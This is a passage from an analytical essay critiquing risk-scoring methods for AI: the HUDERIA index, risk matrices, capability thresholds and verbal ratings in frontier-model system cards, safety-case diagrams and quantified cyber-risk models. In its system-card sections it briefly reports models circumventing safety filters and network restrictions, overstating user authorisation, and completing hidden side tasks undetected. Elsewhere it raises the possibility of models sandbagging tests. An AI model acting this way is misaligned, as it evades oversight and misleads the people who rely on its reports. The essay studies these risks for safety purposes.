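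Leslie and colleagues acknowledge that human rights have no predetermined order, and say the gravity scale isn't meant to create one. This defence is reasonable up to a point. The scale ranks harms by how deep and lasting they are, so a grave invasion of privacy can outrank a trivial restriction on movement. Anyone with limited time has to make some comparison of this kind.

But the definitions are clearer for some rights than for others. They always rate a death as catastrophic, but they rate damage to democracy as catastrophic only if it is "catastrophic harm to democratic society", which gives a rater no test to apply. Two careful teams could give the manipulation of one town's election different ratings, anywhere from 2 to 4.

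### Many people or a grave harm

The score for the number of people affected can offset one step of gravity but not two. At equal likelihood, a serious but temporary harm from a system that affects over a million people outranks a lasting harm from a system that affects a few thousand, by 4 points to 3.5. A minor harm can't outrank that lasting harm, however many people the system affects.

Likelihood can offset a much larger difference in gravity. Suppose two systems each affect over a million people. A very likely temporary harm from one scores 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, which is rated very high. An unlikely catastrophe from the other scores 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, the maximum for any unlikely harm, which is rated only high. This fits badly with Leslie and colleagues' stated aim of giving severity significantly more weight than likelihood. Gravity and likelihood both run from 1 to 4, so only the points for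 people give severity extra weight.

Those points also measure the size of the system, not the number of people each harm affects. Every harm in a project gets the same score for people, because the score comes from one question about the whole system. If the benefits model discriminated against 3,000 claimants and made 12 families homeless, both harms would get 1. The score can therefore raise or lower all the numbers in a project, but it can't change how the harms rank.

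### Why the scores add up

Leslie and colleagues add the scores because they consider the categories approximately logarithmic, citing Levine's work on logarithmic bands. They also cite Cox's and Krisper's criticisms of risk matrices. However, adding requires a point to stand for the same factor on every scale, and on their scales it doesn't.

Each tenfold increase in the number of people adds half a point, so a full point corresponds to a hundredfold increase. Moving from "likely" to "very likely" also adds a full point, but "likely" already means that the harm will probably happen, so "very likely" can't be more than about twice as likely.

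Part of the mismatch is deliberate, since Leslie and colleagues gave the number of people half the weight of the other two ratings. If a step of gravity means ten times as bad, harm to a hundred times as many people counts as only ten times worse under their weights. Somebody could defend that as a moral judgement, perhaps because a grave violation shouldn't be obscured by many small ones. But it needs its own defence, because using logarithms doesn't justify a weight of half.

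They also acknowledge that nobody can reduce human rights risks to a cost-benefit calculation, and that the outputs may be coarse. The number is therefore provisional. In the later impact assessment, teams follow United Nations guidance, ranking harms by severity and treating probability as secondary at most. Teams also consider how far a harm can be remedied, which the number does not score separately.

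Leslie and colleagues say they stress-tested how the scores fall into the bands, but some errors remain. They describe a serious, likely harm from a system affecting up to 10,000 people as "high", although their scores give 2 + 0.5 + 3 = 5.5, which is moderate. They may have meant a critical harm, which would score 6.5. The printed grid also has no column for a minor harm from a system affecting 10,001 to 100,000 people. These errors are easy to fix, but the first could leave a team unsure which level applies.

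### What the Council adopted instead

The Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), usually called HUDERIA, no longer includes the risk index number. It lists four things a team may consider: the seriousness of a harm, its scope, its reversibility and its probability. It has no scores, formula or bands. National authorities or project teams can choose a calculation, a matrix, a set of rules or plain judgement. The assurance case is also no longer one of the four main parts, and the last part is now a plan for reducing harms and providing remedies.

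Some of the changes are improvements. Teams consider reversibility from the start, and scope covers how vulnerable people are and how long the effects last. The guidance suggests that any method for combining the ratings should take account of grave harms to a few people as well as slight harms to many. It also includes "zero questions" about whether to build the system at all, such as whether existing technology would solve the problem better. Teams can't answer these questions with a risk score, because it doesn't measure benefits.

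Other changes make the process easier to avoid. The Turing proposal calls for consultation with experts and stakeholders at every level of risk, but under HUDERIA, stakeholder engagement is something teams can consider. A team may also be able to skip the rest of the process if the impacts it has found are "insignificant or unlikely". Read literally, this could excuse an unlikely catastrophe. With the risk index number, an unlikely catastrophe would score at least 5.5, and people outside the team would have to confirm that it was unlikely. Losing that check is a serious weakness, because a team can easily enter a low likelihood that is hard to verify.

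The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) adds questions and examples but no scores. One question is how many people a system could affect. The examples range from a chatbot for survivors of domestic violence, at a local organisation with 60 employees, to an identity platform for over 50 million people. The chatbot is listed as "small", but wrong advice about a shelter could get somebody killed. The Turing number works fairly well here, since a possible death would get 4 + 0.5 + 2 = 6.5, which is high.

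One recorded reason for leaving the formula open is the assumption that national authorities know their own political, economic and social circumstances best. It appears in an undated confidential draft by the CAI Secretariat (the staff of the Council's AI committee), which the civil liberties group Statewatch has put online. The draft lists gravity, scope and likelihood as the components of a "risk calibration mechanism" but lets each country choose how to combine them. However, it also promises a uniform approach with objective criteria, which is hard to achieve if every country picks its own formula.

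The committee's later decisions are consistent with this. When it adopted the first part of the model in November 2025, it recalled the model's "non-binding and inspirational character" (Council of Europe, 2025). A fixed cut-off at 6.5 would not have fitted easily into such a text. The committee also considered a further set of resources, called "D", and left it out. The published footnote doesn't describe its contents, so there is no basis for assuming that it contained a scoring method.

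### Sorting two hundred projects

The best argument for a number is that governments have many AI projects and little time. A ministry with 200 proposals can't hold a citizens' jury for each, but a common score would let it choose quickly. The weights are public, so a critic can dispute them, and a team can lower its score only by changing a rating that others can question. Under HUDERIA, two teams in the same ministry could use different methods on the same software and reach different conclusions, and an outsider would struggle to tell why.

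But a shared formula makes projects comparable only if the teams also interpret the ratings the same way. The likelihood scale has no percentages and, like the health service's, no unit. A false accusation may be unlikely to humiliate any particular claimant, but false accusations will almost certainly humiliate at least one of 60,000 claimants. One team could reasonably rate the likelihood 1 and another 4, which would move the harm from low to high.

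The project's level also depends only on its highest number, so thirty harms at 6 count for less than one at 6.5.

A ministry could sort its projects by rules instead. Under the Secretariat's draft, a system may pose significant risk if its output substantially informs decisions that affect people's rights in a listed field, such as policing, the courts or public benefits. The housing benefit model would qualify without anybody guessing how likely it was to discriminate. Such a rule is simpler and harder to manipulate than a sum of three ratings. It would also cover a large share of what governments do with AI, so the ministry would still have to decide which of those projects to examine first.

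## Risk ratings in the safety cases of frontier AI developers

Companies that build general-purpose AI models have a harder version of the ministry's problem, because people can use a single model for almost anything, from homework to hacking. Researchers call the most capable of these models "frontier" models. Some researchers have proposed that frontier developers rate risks on a matrix, as engineers in other industries do. The developers mostly set thresholds for what a model can do and describe the remaining risk with words such as "low".

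### Two early proposals

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed ten techniques from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They wrote for companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or beats people at a wide range of mental tasks. They strongly recommended three of the techniques, including the risk matrix. Both later co-wrote Buhl and colleagues' proposal for frontier safety cases.

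In their matrix, a company ranks consequence and likelihood, then assigns a priority directly to each combination instead of multiplying the ranks. They suggest adding a "global" level above "catastrophic" and giving consequence more weight than likelihood. A global harm of middling likelihood could then get the top priority, while a "major" harm, two levels lower, would get only the second priority even at the highest likelihood. If the company multiplied ranks from 1 to 5, both would score 15.

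The extra level fills a gap, because the scale for AI harms that Koessler and Schuett build on counts a single death as "catastrophic" and so gives a fatal accident the same rating as a pandemic.

They are less confident about the inputs. To rate consequences, a company may have to compare deaths with lasting environmental damage or a public that can no longer agree on basic facts. To estimate likelihood, they suggest the Delphi technique, in which experts make forecasts, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. They accept that the results may be highly speculative.

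A company could instead rate the sources of a catastrophe. For example, rather than guessing the chance of a terrorist attack with a new pathogen, it could rate the chance that users get past each of the model's safeguards, which it can at least test. But the more finely a company divides a risk, the lower each part will score, so Koessler and Schuett want the level of detail to be consistent. This is the same problem as MOD's accident splitting, but it's harder to prevent here because a company could divide "takeover by misaligned AI" into five dangerous capabilities or fifty, whereas engineers can count the fuel pipes in an aircraft.

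Another option is to replace likelihood with vulnerability, a rating of how weak the defences are. A company can inspect its own defences much more easily than it can predict a catastrophe. However, a vulnerability rating gives little information about how many people will try to get past those defences, or how determined they will be.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), published by the security firm Trail of Bits, starts its proposal from the American military standard. Each hazard gets a "Hazard Risk Index" based on the product of its probability and severity. A team recalculates the index after each set of safety measures until it has eliminated all undesirable risk.

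The military standard is an odd basis for an index that multiplies probability by severity, since revision C warned against multiplying and revision E has no numbers in its grid. A team could use real probabilities in Khlaaf's index, but severity comes in categories, so the product would still depend on how somebody numbered them. The team would also have to get the probabilities elsewhere. Khlaaf leaves estimating them outside the scope of the paper, because the designers of a machine learning model determine how it learns but not what it learns.

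The more useful part of the proposal is to define where a system is supposed to work before rating its hazards. Makers of driverless cars already do this with an "operational design domain", which might cover motorways in clear weather but not city streets in snow. Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess a general-purpose model for every conceivable task, so a team should assess each application separately. Aviation regulators similarly certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general.

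This would work well for a hospital that uses a model to draft letters. It helps the model's developer less, because some of the worst harms would come from people, such as terrorists, who ignore the intended use and act outside the operational design domain.

### A scale that stops at one death

Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, include a multiplied matrix in their catalogue of risks and safety measures for general-purpose AI. They put the catalogue in the public domain so that people who write standards can copy its text directly. Its entry on risk matrices gives examples for the two ends of each scale:

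| Level | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 1% | Mild inconvenience to the user |
| 5 | More than 90% | A death, or financial damage above $10 million |

The entry leaves levels 2 to 4 open. A team multiplies the two levels and concentrates on the risks with the highest scores. These are some of the results:

| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Score | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
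| A 0.9% chance of a million deaths | 1 | 5 | 5 | 9,000 |
| A one-in-a-billion chance of one death | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.000000001 |
| A near-certain mild inconvenience | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| A near-certain harm of severity 2 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 0 |

The first two risks differ by a factor of nine trillion but get the same score. A slightly annoying chatbot gets that score too. The harm of severity 2 could be anything from an inconvenience to a death, depending on how the team fills in the scale. In either case, a team that followed the scores would deal with it before the 0.9% chance of a million deaths.

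Adding the levels put the blood infections in the right order, but it doesn't help here, where the sums are 6, 6, 6 and 7. Most AI catastrophes would fall where the lowest likelihood band, which has no minimum, meets the highest severity band, which has no maximum.

Gipiškis and colleagues offer these bands only as examples, in a catalogue that describes measures but gives no guidance on when to use them, so it would be unfair to treat the bands as a finished method. But a standards committee could copy the paragraph as it stands, and the example also lacks a time period. A chance of less than 1% could be per conversation, per year or over the model's lifetime.

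A better grid could have ten tenfold bands for deaths, from one person to more than the world's population, and ten for likelihood, from certainty down to one in ten billion. It would be easy to draw but hard to use, because the team would have to decide whether the chance of a million deaths is 1 in 200 or 1 in 200 million. No accident records exist for estimating that chance, so two careful teams could place the same model six likelihood bands apart.

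Somebody also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, which Gipiškis and colleagues call arguably the most difficult step. In a mature industry, engineers may be able to look up an approved limit in a technical standard, but they can't do this for general-purpose AI. Gipiškis and colleagues argue that, under the European Union's AI Act, the developer's safety team and managers shouldn't make the moral part of the decision alone, and that it should involve finding out what society as a whole accepts.

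### When the harm could be extinction

An open-ended severity scale causes the opposite problem. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity "would appear to be infinite".

If a developer scores extinction as infinitely severe, any probability of extinction above zero gives an infinite risk score. A model with a 1 in 10 chance of causing extinction would get the same score as a model with a 1 in 10 trillion chance. A safeguard that made extinction a thousand times less likely wouldn't change the score, so the developer couldn't use it to choose between models or safeguards.

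A developer can avoid this by counting deaths. Eight billion people are alive, so a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone is 8,000 expected deaths. This figure is finite, but it is still far larger than most entries in a hazard log. If one expert raises the estimate to two in a million, the total rises by another 8,000, which could easily exceed all the other entries combined. Including the future generations who would never be born makes the number far larger. The total then depends almost entirely on a tiny probability that nobody can measure.

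Feakins and colleagues propose using the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle because it could allow a developer to release a model despite some remaining risk.

Under Asquith's test, no sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to an infinite risk, so ALARP alone would require the developer to keep adding safeguards forever. British regulators would also first ask whether the risk was intolerable, and if it was, cost would hardly matter. ALARP works only if the developer accepts that extinction has a finite weight.

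It is more helpful for choosing the next safeguard. A developer can sometimes judge, without knowing the total risk, whether another month of testing would catch many more problems. But HSE's inspectors mostly rely on established good practice for such questions, and Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI doesn't yet have the standards that other industries use to set their safety requirements.

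Also, the developer pays for a delay, while everybody bears the risk of a catastrophe. The mine owner likewise paid for delays while his miners bore the risk, but they at least had a court that could overrule him.

### Thresholds for what a model can do

Developers can postpone estimating how likely harm is by first assessing what a model can do. If its capabilities cross a threshold, they apply a matching set of safeguards. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and Anthropic has a system of AI Safety Levels. Feakins and colleagues compare both to safety integrity levels, the family that includes the car industry's ASIL ratings. All of these schemes turn a judgement about danger into a required level of protection. But car makers share a published standard, while AI developers have set their own levels under voluntary commitments.

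Legal requirements are beginning to influence how developers assess risk. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework that documents how it assesses and reduces risk under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and a California law on frontier models.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, shows how such thresholds work in practice. A system card is a report on a model's abilities and safety tests that a developer publishes with the model. Anthropic considers four kinds of catastrophic risk:

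| Threshold | What a model must be able to do | Does Opus 5 meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them | Yes, as a precaution |
| New chemical or biological weapons (CB-2) | Stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop them | No |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Act on its own and conceal it, while people rely on it heavily and give it wide access | Yes |
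| Automated research | Fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as AI or weapons | No |

These definitions are much more concrete than "severity 5". They fix the severity at catastrophe and describe abilities that a developer can partly test. For CB-1, Opus 5 scored 0.59 on virology questions with images, while experts averaged 0.22. It reached Anthropic's benchmark on two longer virology tasks, but missed the benchmark on a test of whether it could get dangerous DNA sequences past commercial screening.

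Anthropic has no formula for deciding from these scores whether a model crosses CB-1. It says that it is difficult to be fully confident either way, but that Opus 5 is more capable than earlier models it had already treated as crossing. It therefore applies the safeguards, which makes the exact answer less important. This resembles the rule that might have helped the Nimrod team, of assuming the worst until somebody has checked the evidence for a lower rating.

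A precaution like this is easier to take when the safeguards already exist. The "no" for CB-2 needs its own evidence, and the scores were not reassuring. On the automated biology tests, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5, Anthropic's stronger model, and slightly better on some. To show that Opus 5 was nevertheless less capable, Anthropic described an experiment in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one attempt and none in the other, in which it produced no output for the last eight hours.

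The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, doesn't accept this reasoning. He argues that what matters is how much a smart user could get out of the model, and that nobody competent would spend $10,000 on a study and then watch the model do nothing for eight hours. This is a good objection, because the experiment may show that Opus 5 is unreliable without supervision, but the threshold concerns a well-resourced team that could supervise it. Three runs are also very little evidence, and Anthropic says it hasn't done these experiments at scale.

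Thresholds also don't give the developer a likelihood. They can show that a model could help somebody make a weapon, but not how many people will try or how often the safeguards will stop them. Anthropic adds that judgement in words, describing the risk from CB-1 with its safeguards in place as "low but still not negligible".

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic changed its wording for alignment risk during the summer of 2026. Alignment risk is the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions in a way that contributes to a catastrophe. This can happen without a terrorist or other malicious user.

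| Date in 2026 | Model | Anthropic's rating of alignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June | Claude Sonnet 5 | Very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Very low |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 | Low |

The June rating comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5. The rating shows that "very low" covered more than one level of risk, which is a verbal form of range compression. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, quotes a similar rating for an earlier model, "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". He argues that models' capabilities are growing faster than developers' ability to align them, so the risk keeps rising while the rating stays "very low". Anthropic did at least state that the risk had risen within the category, which a matrix cell alone would not have shown.

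Anthropic rated the risk from Opus 5 "very low" by comparing the model with Fable 5, which already had that rating. Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying tendencies, and its ability to act covertly gave Anthropic no reason to be less confident. During internal use, Opus 5 had occasionally tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions, but in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored, and always to finish a user's task.

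This is a reasonable way to save work, but it makes the ratings depend on each other. If the rating for Fable 5 was too low, so was the rating for Opus 5.

The September rating appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic attributes the change to "increased uncertainty" after incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests, which it had discussed in an August risk report.

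A reader could not have predicted the new rating from the routine measurements. In an automated audit of misaligned behaviour, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 but better than Sonnet 5, whose risk had been rated "very low" two months earlier. Monitoring again found problems in fewer than 0.01% of outputs, such as the model exaggerating what a user had authorised. However, Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection. Anthropic treats this as only weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, and doesn't give it as the reason for the new rating.

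Raising the rating was probably right. An unexpected incident shows that the earlier tests missed something, so it should reduce confidence in every rating that relied on them, even if the next model does well on the same tests. By contrast, the MOD completed the Nimrod's safety case with the fire risk classed as "tolerable" the year after a hot-air duct ruptured on another aircraft.

It's still hard to know what changed, because neither card's summary gives a probability for "low" or "very low", or a period such as a year over which it applies. One reader could take the change to be from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000, and another from 1% to 5%. The volunteers who read climate reports disagreed about what "very unlikely" meant even when they could open an official table of definitions. Readers also can't compare "low" with a numerical target such as Buhl and colleagues' illustrative limit.

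Under the US military's risk matrix, raising a hazard's risk level can change who has to sign off on it. Anthropic released the model, and in its September summary it doesn't connect the increase in risk from "very low" to "low" with any new sign-off or safeguard.

### Drawing the argument instead

A safety case can also show how each claim follows from the evidence without using ratings. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way to diagram this. The main claim, called a goal, is at the top. Below it are smaller goals that together should establish it, and at the bottom are references to test results and other data. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case that used GSN.

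Their own example for a frontier model starts from the goal that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". Below this goal are two hazardous events: the model helps somebody make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the model only pretends to share its developers' aims. For each event, the argument covers controls during development, at release and afterwards.

The weapons branch gives reasoning that a score of 8 would omit. A model picks up information about weapons from its training data, which is too vast to clean completely, so the developer trains the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. Because that training is imperfect, the developer also uses deliberative alignment to reduce the harmful answers that still get through. Training on feedback can also make a model more likely to flatter its users, and somebody has to accept that side effect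 explicitly.

The notation also helps a critic find a missing step. Feakins and colleagues object to an earlier template in which evidence directly supported the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", with no argument connecting the two. Suppose the evidence is that a model failed 50 hacking tasks. The developer still has to argue that the tasks resemble real attacks, that the testers got the model's best performance, and that a criminal with better tools wouldn't succeed. Any of these claims could be false even if the test result is correct.

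They also complain more broadly that safety cases for frontier AI concentrate on the moment of release. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not just because it passed its tests. A developer that tests only the finished model can give fewer reasons why it should be safe in situations that nobody tested.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has objected that safety cases are bad for people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence, from the start of development. The reply describes good practice, but collecting evidence and diagramming its links to claims doesn't guarantee a coherent argument. The Military Aviation Authority complained that too many British safety cases were stores of evidence that lacked one.

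The York researchers' example is also only an illustration. Its evidence comes from published research on various models, so it doesn't show that a developer could complete the argument for a real model. Somebody still has to choose which hazards go at the top. One definition they discuss, from Clymer and colleagues, covers harms of billions of dollars or thousands of deaths. A safety case with that cut-off might leave out the harm done by a model that flatters people into bad decisions.

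### Putting a number on confidence

A clear argument can still leave a reader unsure how much to believe it. GSN has a marker for claims that come with a statement of confidence, and researchers have proposed ways to express that confidence as a number.

Confidence in a whole argument is difficult to calculate from confidence in each of its claims, because it also depends on how errors in the claims are related. Suppose an argument needs ten claims to be true, and each is held with 95% confidence. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The chance is 95% if the claims are either all true or all false, and only 50% if no two can be false at once.

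Claims about AI models often depend on each other. Gipiškis and colleagues note that a model might deliberately underperform in tests so that people classify it as safe. If that happened, every claim based on those tests could fail at once.

The number also depends on how the authors draw the diagram. If they split the same argument into twenty claims and again give each 95%, the result falls to 36%, assuming the claims are independent. Careful authors would give the smaller claims more confidence, about 97.5% each, which would keep the result near 60%. But probably few people can feel the difference between 95% and 97.5% confidence.

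High confidence in a safety argument can also be much less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose an argument puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10 million, and the developer is 99% sure that the argument is sound. If the chance is 1 in 1,000 when the argument is wrong, the overall chance is about 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000. That is a hundred times the argument's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the argument is wrong. For very rare disasters, a developer therefore learns more by looking for mistakes in the argument than by refining its estimate.

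### Can prose hide a guess too?

A defender of scores could argue that guesses are at least as easy to hide in prose as in numbers. If a team rates a hazard's likelihood as 2, a critic knows what the team believed and can challenge it. If the team writes that its safeguards are "robust", a critic may not know what would make that claim wrong. Prose is also harder to compare across forty hazards, and a good writer can make a weak argument sound better than it is.

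The objection is right about adjectives. "Very low" and "low" are ranks on an ordinal scale, just as 1 and 2 are, and writing them as words doesn't make them an argument. The objection is weaker against prose that gives reasons. Thezvi could dispute Anthropic's judgement on CB-2 because Anthropic had described the protein experiment, including the eight hours of silence. If Anthropic had published only a 2 for likelihood, Thezvi could have disputed only the number.

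Numbers are most useful when they describe something that people can measure. Anthropic said that Opus 5 didn't cross the threshold for automated research because AI hadn't produced a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's progress, and because the model was "not close to substituting" for the company's researchers. An outsider with access to Anthropic's records could check the first reason much more easily than the second.

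Even a numerical threshold leaves room for judgement. In a test of the ability to run influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without its usual refusals scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated people and the test seemed too easy to distinguish between strong models. Both reasons are plausible, but Anthropic also designed the threshold and ran the test, so readers would trust the conclusion more if an outside party had reached it.

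A developer could make its verbal ratings easier to check by stating in advance what would change them. For example, it might commit to raising its alignment risk rating from "very low" to "low" after one confirmed break-in by a model, and to pausing a release after a second. Critics could then debate those conditions before anyone knew which model they would affect.

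## Quantified risk models as a replacement

A quantified risk model replaces words such as "very low" with estimates in real units, such as dollars lost per year, and shows how uncertain those estimates are. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, is one of the first attempts to build such models for AI. It covers nine kinds of cyberattack that criminals or states might carry out with AI's help. It argues that capability thresholds measure a source of risk rather than the risk itself, so a developer that relies on them can't tell how much its safeguards reduce the risk.

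### From a ransomware gang to dollars per year

Each model starts with a scenario, which combines an attacker, a target and a method. In one scenario, a gang of about ten people uses a flaw in a public web application to break into a firm with 75 to 250 employees. The gang copies the firm's files, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom.

The team then estimates the yearly loss in a world where AI gives attackers no useful help:

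| Quantity | Estimate without AI |
|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 |
| Attacks per gang per year | 200 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 6.4% |
| Cost of a successful attack | $0.8 million |
| **Loss per year (the product)** | **$102 million** |

The 6.4% is the product of the chances of success at each step, because the gang has to succeed at all of them. For example, the team gave the gang a 65% chance of spreading through the firm's network and an 80% chance of encrypting the files at the end. The cost consists of $650,000 for recovery and an average ransom of $165,000, assuming 30% of victims pay $550,000.

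Figures like these can be compared with other evidence. They imply about $210,000 in ransoms per gang member per year, before costs. If everyone in the trade earned that much, the worldwide total would be about $600 million, which is not far from one estimate of $813 million for 2024.

To account for AI, the team asked experts how the figures would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve hacking tasks up to a certain difficulty. The tasks came from two benchmarks, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software vulnerabilities). Some of the estimates are only loosely related to the benchmark behind them. For example, the team used Cybench to estimate how ransom negotiations would go, on the grounds that its cryptography puzzles indicate how well an attacker could encrypt the files. Murray and colleagues admit that neither benchmark is ideal for this.

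For each figure, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay between those two. The team turned these answers into probability distributions and combined them by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value from each distribution, multiplies the values, and repeats the process many thousands of times. The spread of the products shows how uncertain the final figure is.

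### Nine experts and five invented ones

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They made their estimates, discussed them in a workshop and revised them. One scenario required 50 estimates from each expert, cost about $10,000 and took eight weeks, so the experts made estimates only for the small-firm ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five fictional experts.

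The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about probabilities. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the estimate without AI and had apparently ignored that estimate. Another gave the same answer no matter how difficult the tasks were.

The invented experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, the humans' estimates of how much AI increases the total loss were sometimes more than ten times higher than the invented experts'. The estimates in the other eight models might therefore also have been different if nine humans had made them.

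In the risk models, the best AI of autumn 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms. The language model's invented experts suggested that AI tools might hinder a skilled attacker, which is possible. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than in the risk models without AI. This removed some of the very high values and lowered the average, so part of the apparent drop in risk came from how the language model filled in the ranges.

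For ransomware against small firms, the invented experts' estimates give a most likely loss of about $103 million a year with AI, and a 90% range from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion. The top of that range is about 200 times the bottom, while a single matrix cell in MOD's example covered a factor of 100. The quantified model's estimate of this risk is therefore less precise than that cell appears to be.

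The range is still more informative than the cell, because it shows how little the modellers know. But if a regulator set a limit of $500 million a year, this model couldn't show whether the risk was below it. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, which they consider more useful for comparing risks.

### What one cell would hide

A smaller example shows where such wide ranges come from. Suppose a company wants to know its expected yearly loss from one kind of attack, and an expert gives a 90% range for each of three inputs:

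| Input | Low end | Middle | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Loss per success | $1 million | $10 million | $100 million |

We assume that the inputs are independent and that each follows a lognormal distribution, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. A value ten times the median is then as likely as a value one tenth of it.

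The median yearly loss is the product of the middle values, 100 × 0.001 × $10 million = $1 million. Multiplying the three low ends gives $1,000 and multiplying the three high ends gives $1 billion, but that range is too wide, because three independent guesses are rarely all far off in the same direction. The logarithm of each input has a standard deviation of ln(100) / (2 × 1.645), or about 1.40, so the logarithm of the product has a standard deviation of 1.40 × √3, or about 2.42. The 90% range therefore extends a factor of e^(1.645 × 2.42), or about 54, on either side of the median, from about $19,000 to $54 million.

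The mean is the median multiplied by e^(2.42² / 2), or about $19 million. It is so far above the median because the worst 5% of possibilities contribute nearly four fifths of it.

On a matrix, the company would probably rate this as one successful attack every ten years, costing $10 million, and enter something like likelihood 3 and severity 4. Suppose a second risk has the same middle values, but the company knows its yearly loss to within a factor of two either way, so its mean yearly loss is only about $1.1 million. Both risks go in the same cell, although an insurer would want about 17 times as much to cover the first. This is a different problem from range compression, because the two risks have the same best estimate and differ only in how uncertain that estimate is.

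The quantified model can also rest on an unstated guess, in this case that its inputs are independent. They may not be, since attackers may well try more often when an attack usually works and pays well. If the logarithms of each pair of inputs have a correlation of 0.5, the median stays at $1 million but the mean rises from $19 million to about $360 million. Nobody asked the expert about correlation, yet it matters more than any of the ranges in the table. Murray and colleagues deal with part of this problem by drawing all the values in each simulation run from the same expert, so that a pessimist's high guesses stay together. This doesn't account for links between inputs that the expert never considered.

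### Where the ranks come back

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, start from the same tradition in nuclear power and spaceflight. They argue that assessors should choose probability bands that each span an order of magnitude, because nobody can supply exact probabilities for events without precedent.

An assessor goes through a list of an AI system's capabilities, areas of knowledge and means of acting on the world. For each item, the assessor imagines it at its highest plausible level, with everything else unchanged, and asks what new harm would become possible. The assessor then traces the steps from the system to the harm, writes down the evidence and assumptions, and picks likelihood and severity levels from tables with reference examples. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

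*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) still describes the result in ranks, using a ten-level risk matrix. Severity runs from marginal to globally catastrophic, and likelihood is divided into bands defined by odds. The matrix's bands stand for real quantities, unlike ranks from 1 to 5, but two assessors can still choose different bands.

Multiplying the bands also increases the uncertainty. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest multiplying the chance that a capability exists, the chance that somebody misuses it and the chance that the misuse causes harm. If the assessor knows each chance only to within a tenfold band, the product could lie anywhere in a thousandfold range.

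They accept coarse answers so that they can cover more hazards, and prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. The Nimrod accident supports this preference, since the aircraft's safety case didn't identify the most likely source of the fuel, and a precise model of some other leak wouldn't have helped. SaferAI's nine scenarios, by contrast, are detailed but too narrow to add up to the total risk from AI-assisted cybercrime. A developer could reasonably use the broad method to find the worst hazards and then build detailed models of those.

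### Several teams and one ammonia store

Two hospital teams gave the same antibiotic failures very different scores, and quantified models have the same problem. In ASSURANCE, a European project that published its final report in 2002, seven teams analysed the same ammonia storage facility. Their estimates of how often the same accident would happen differed by orders of magnitude. However, the teams that calculated probabilities largely agreed on which accidents ranked highest.

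The teams were unreliable at producing absolute numbers, which are supposed to justify replacing the matrix, but they ranked the accidents fairly reliably, which is what a matrix is for. This doesn't show that a matrix would have ranked the accidents equally well, since the teams reached their rankings by working through the calculations.

Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers (2017) reviewed the research on whether quantified risk analyses are valid, and found far less of it than one would expect for such a widely used method. Chemical plants have accident records and well-understood physics. AI models have less of both, so separate teams' risk estimates could easily differ even more for AI models than for chemical plants.

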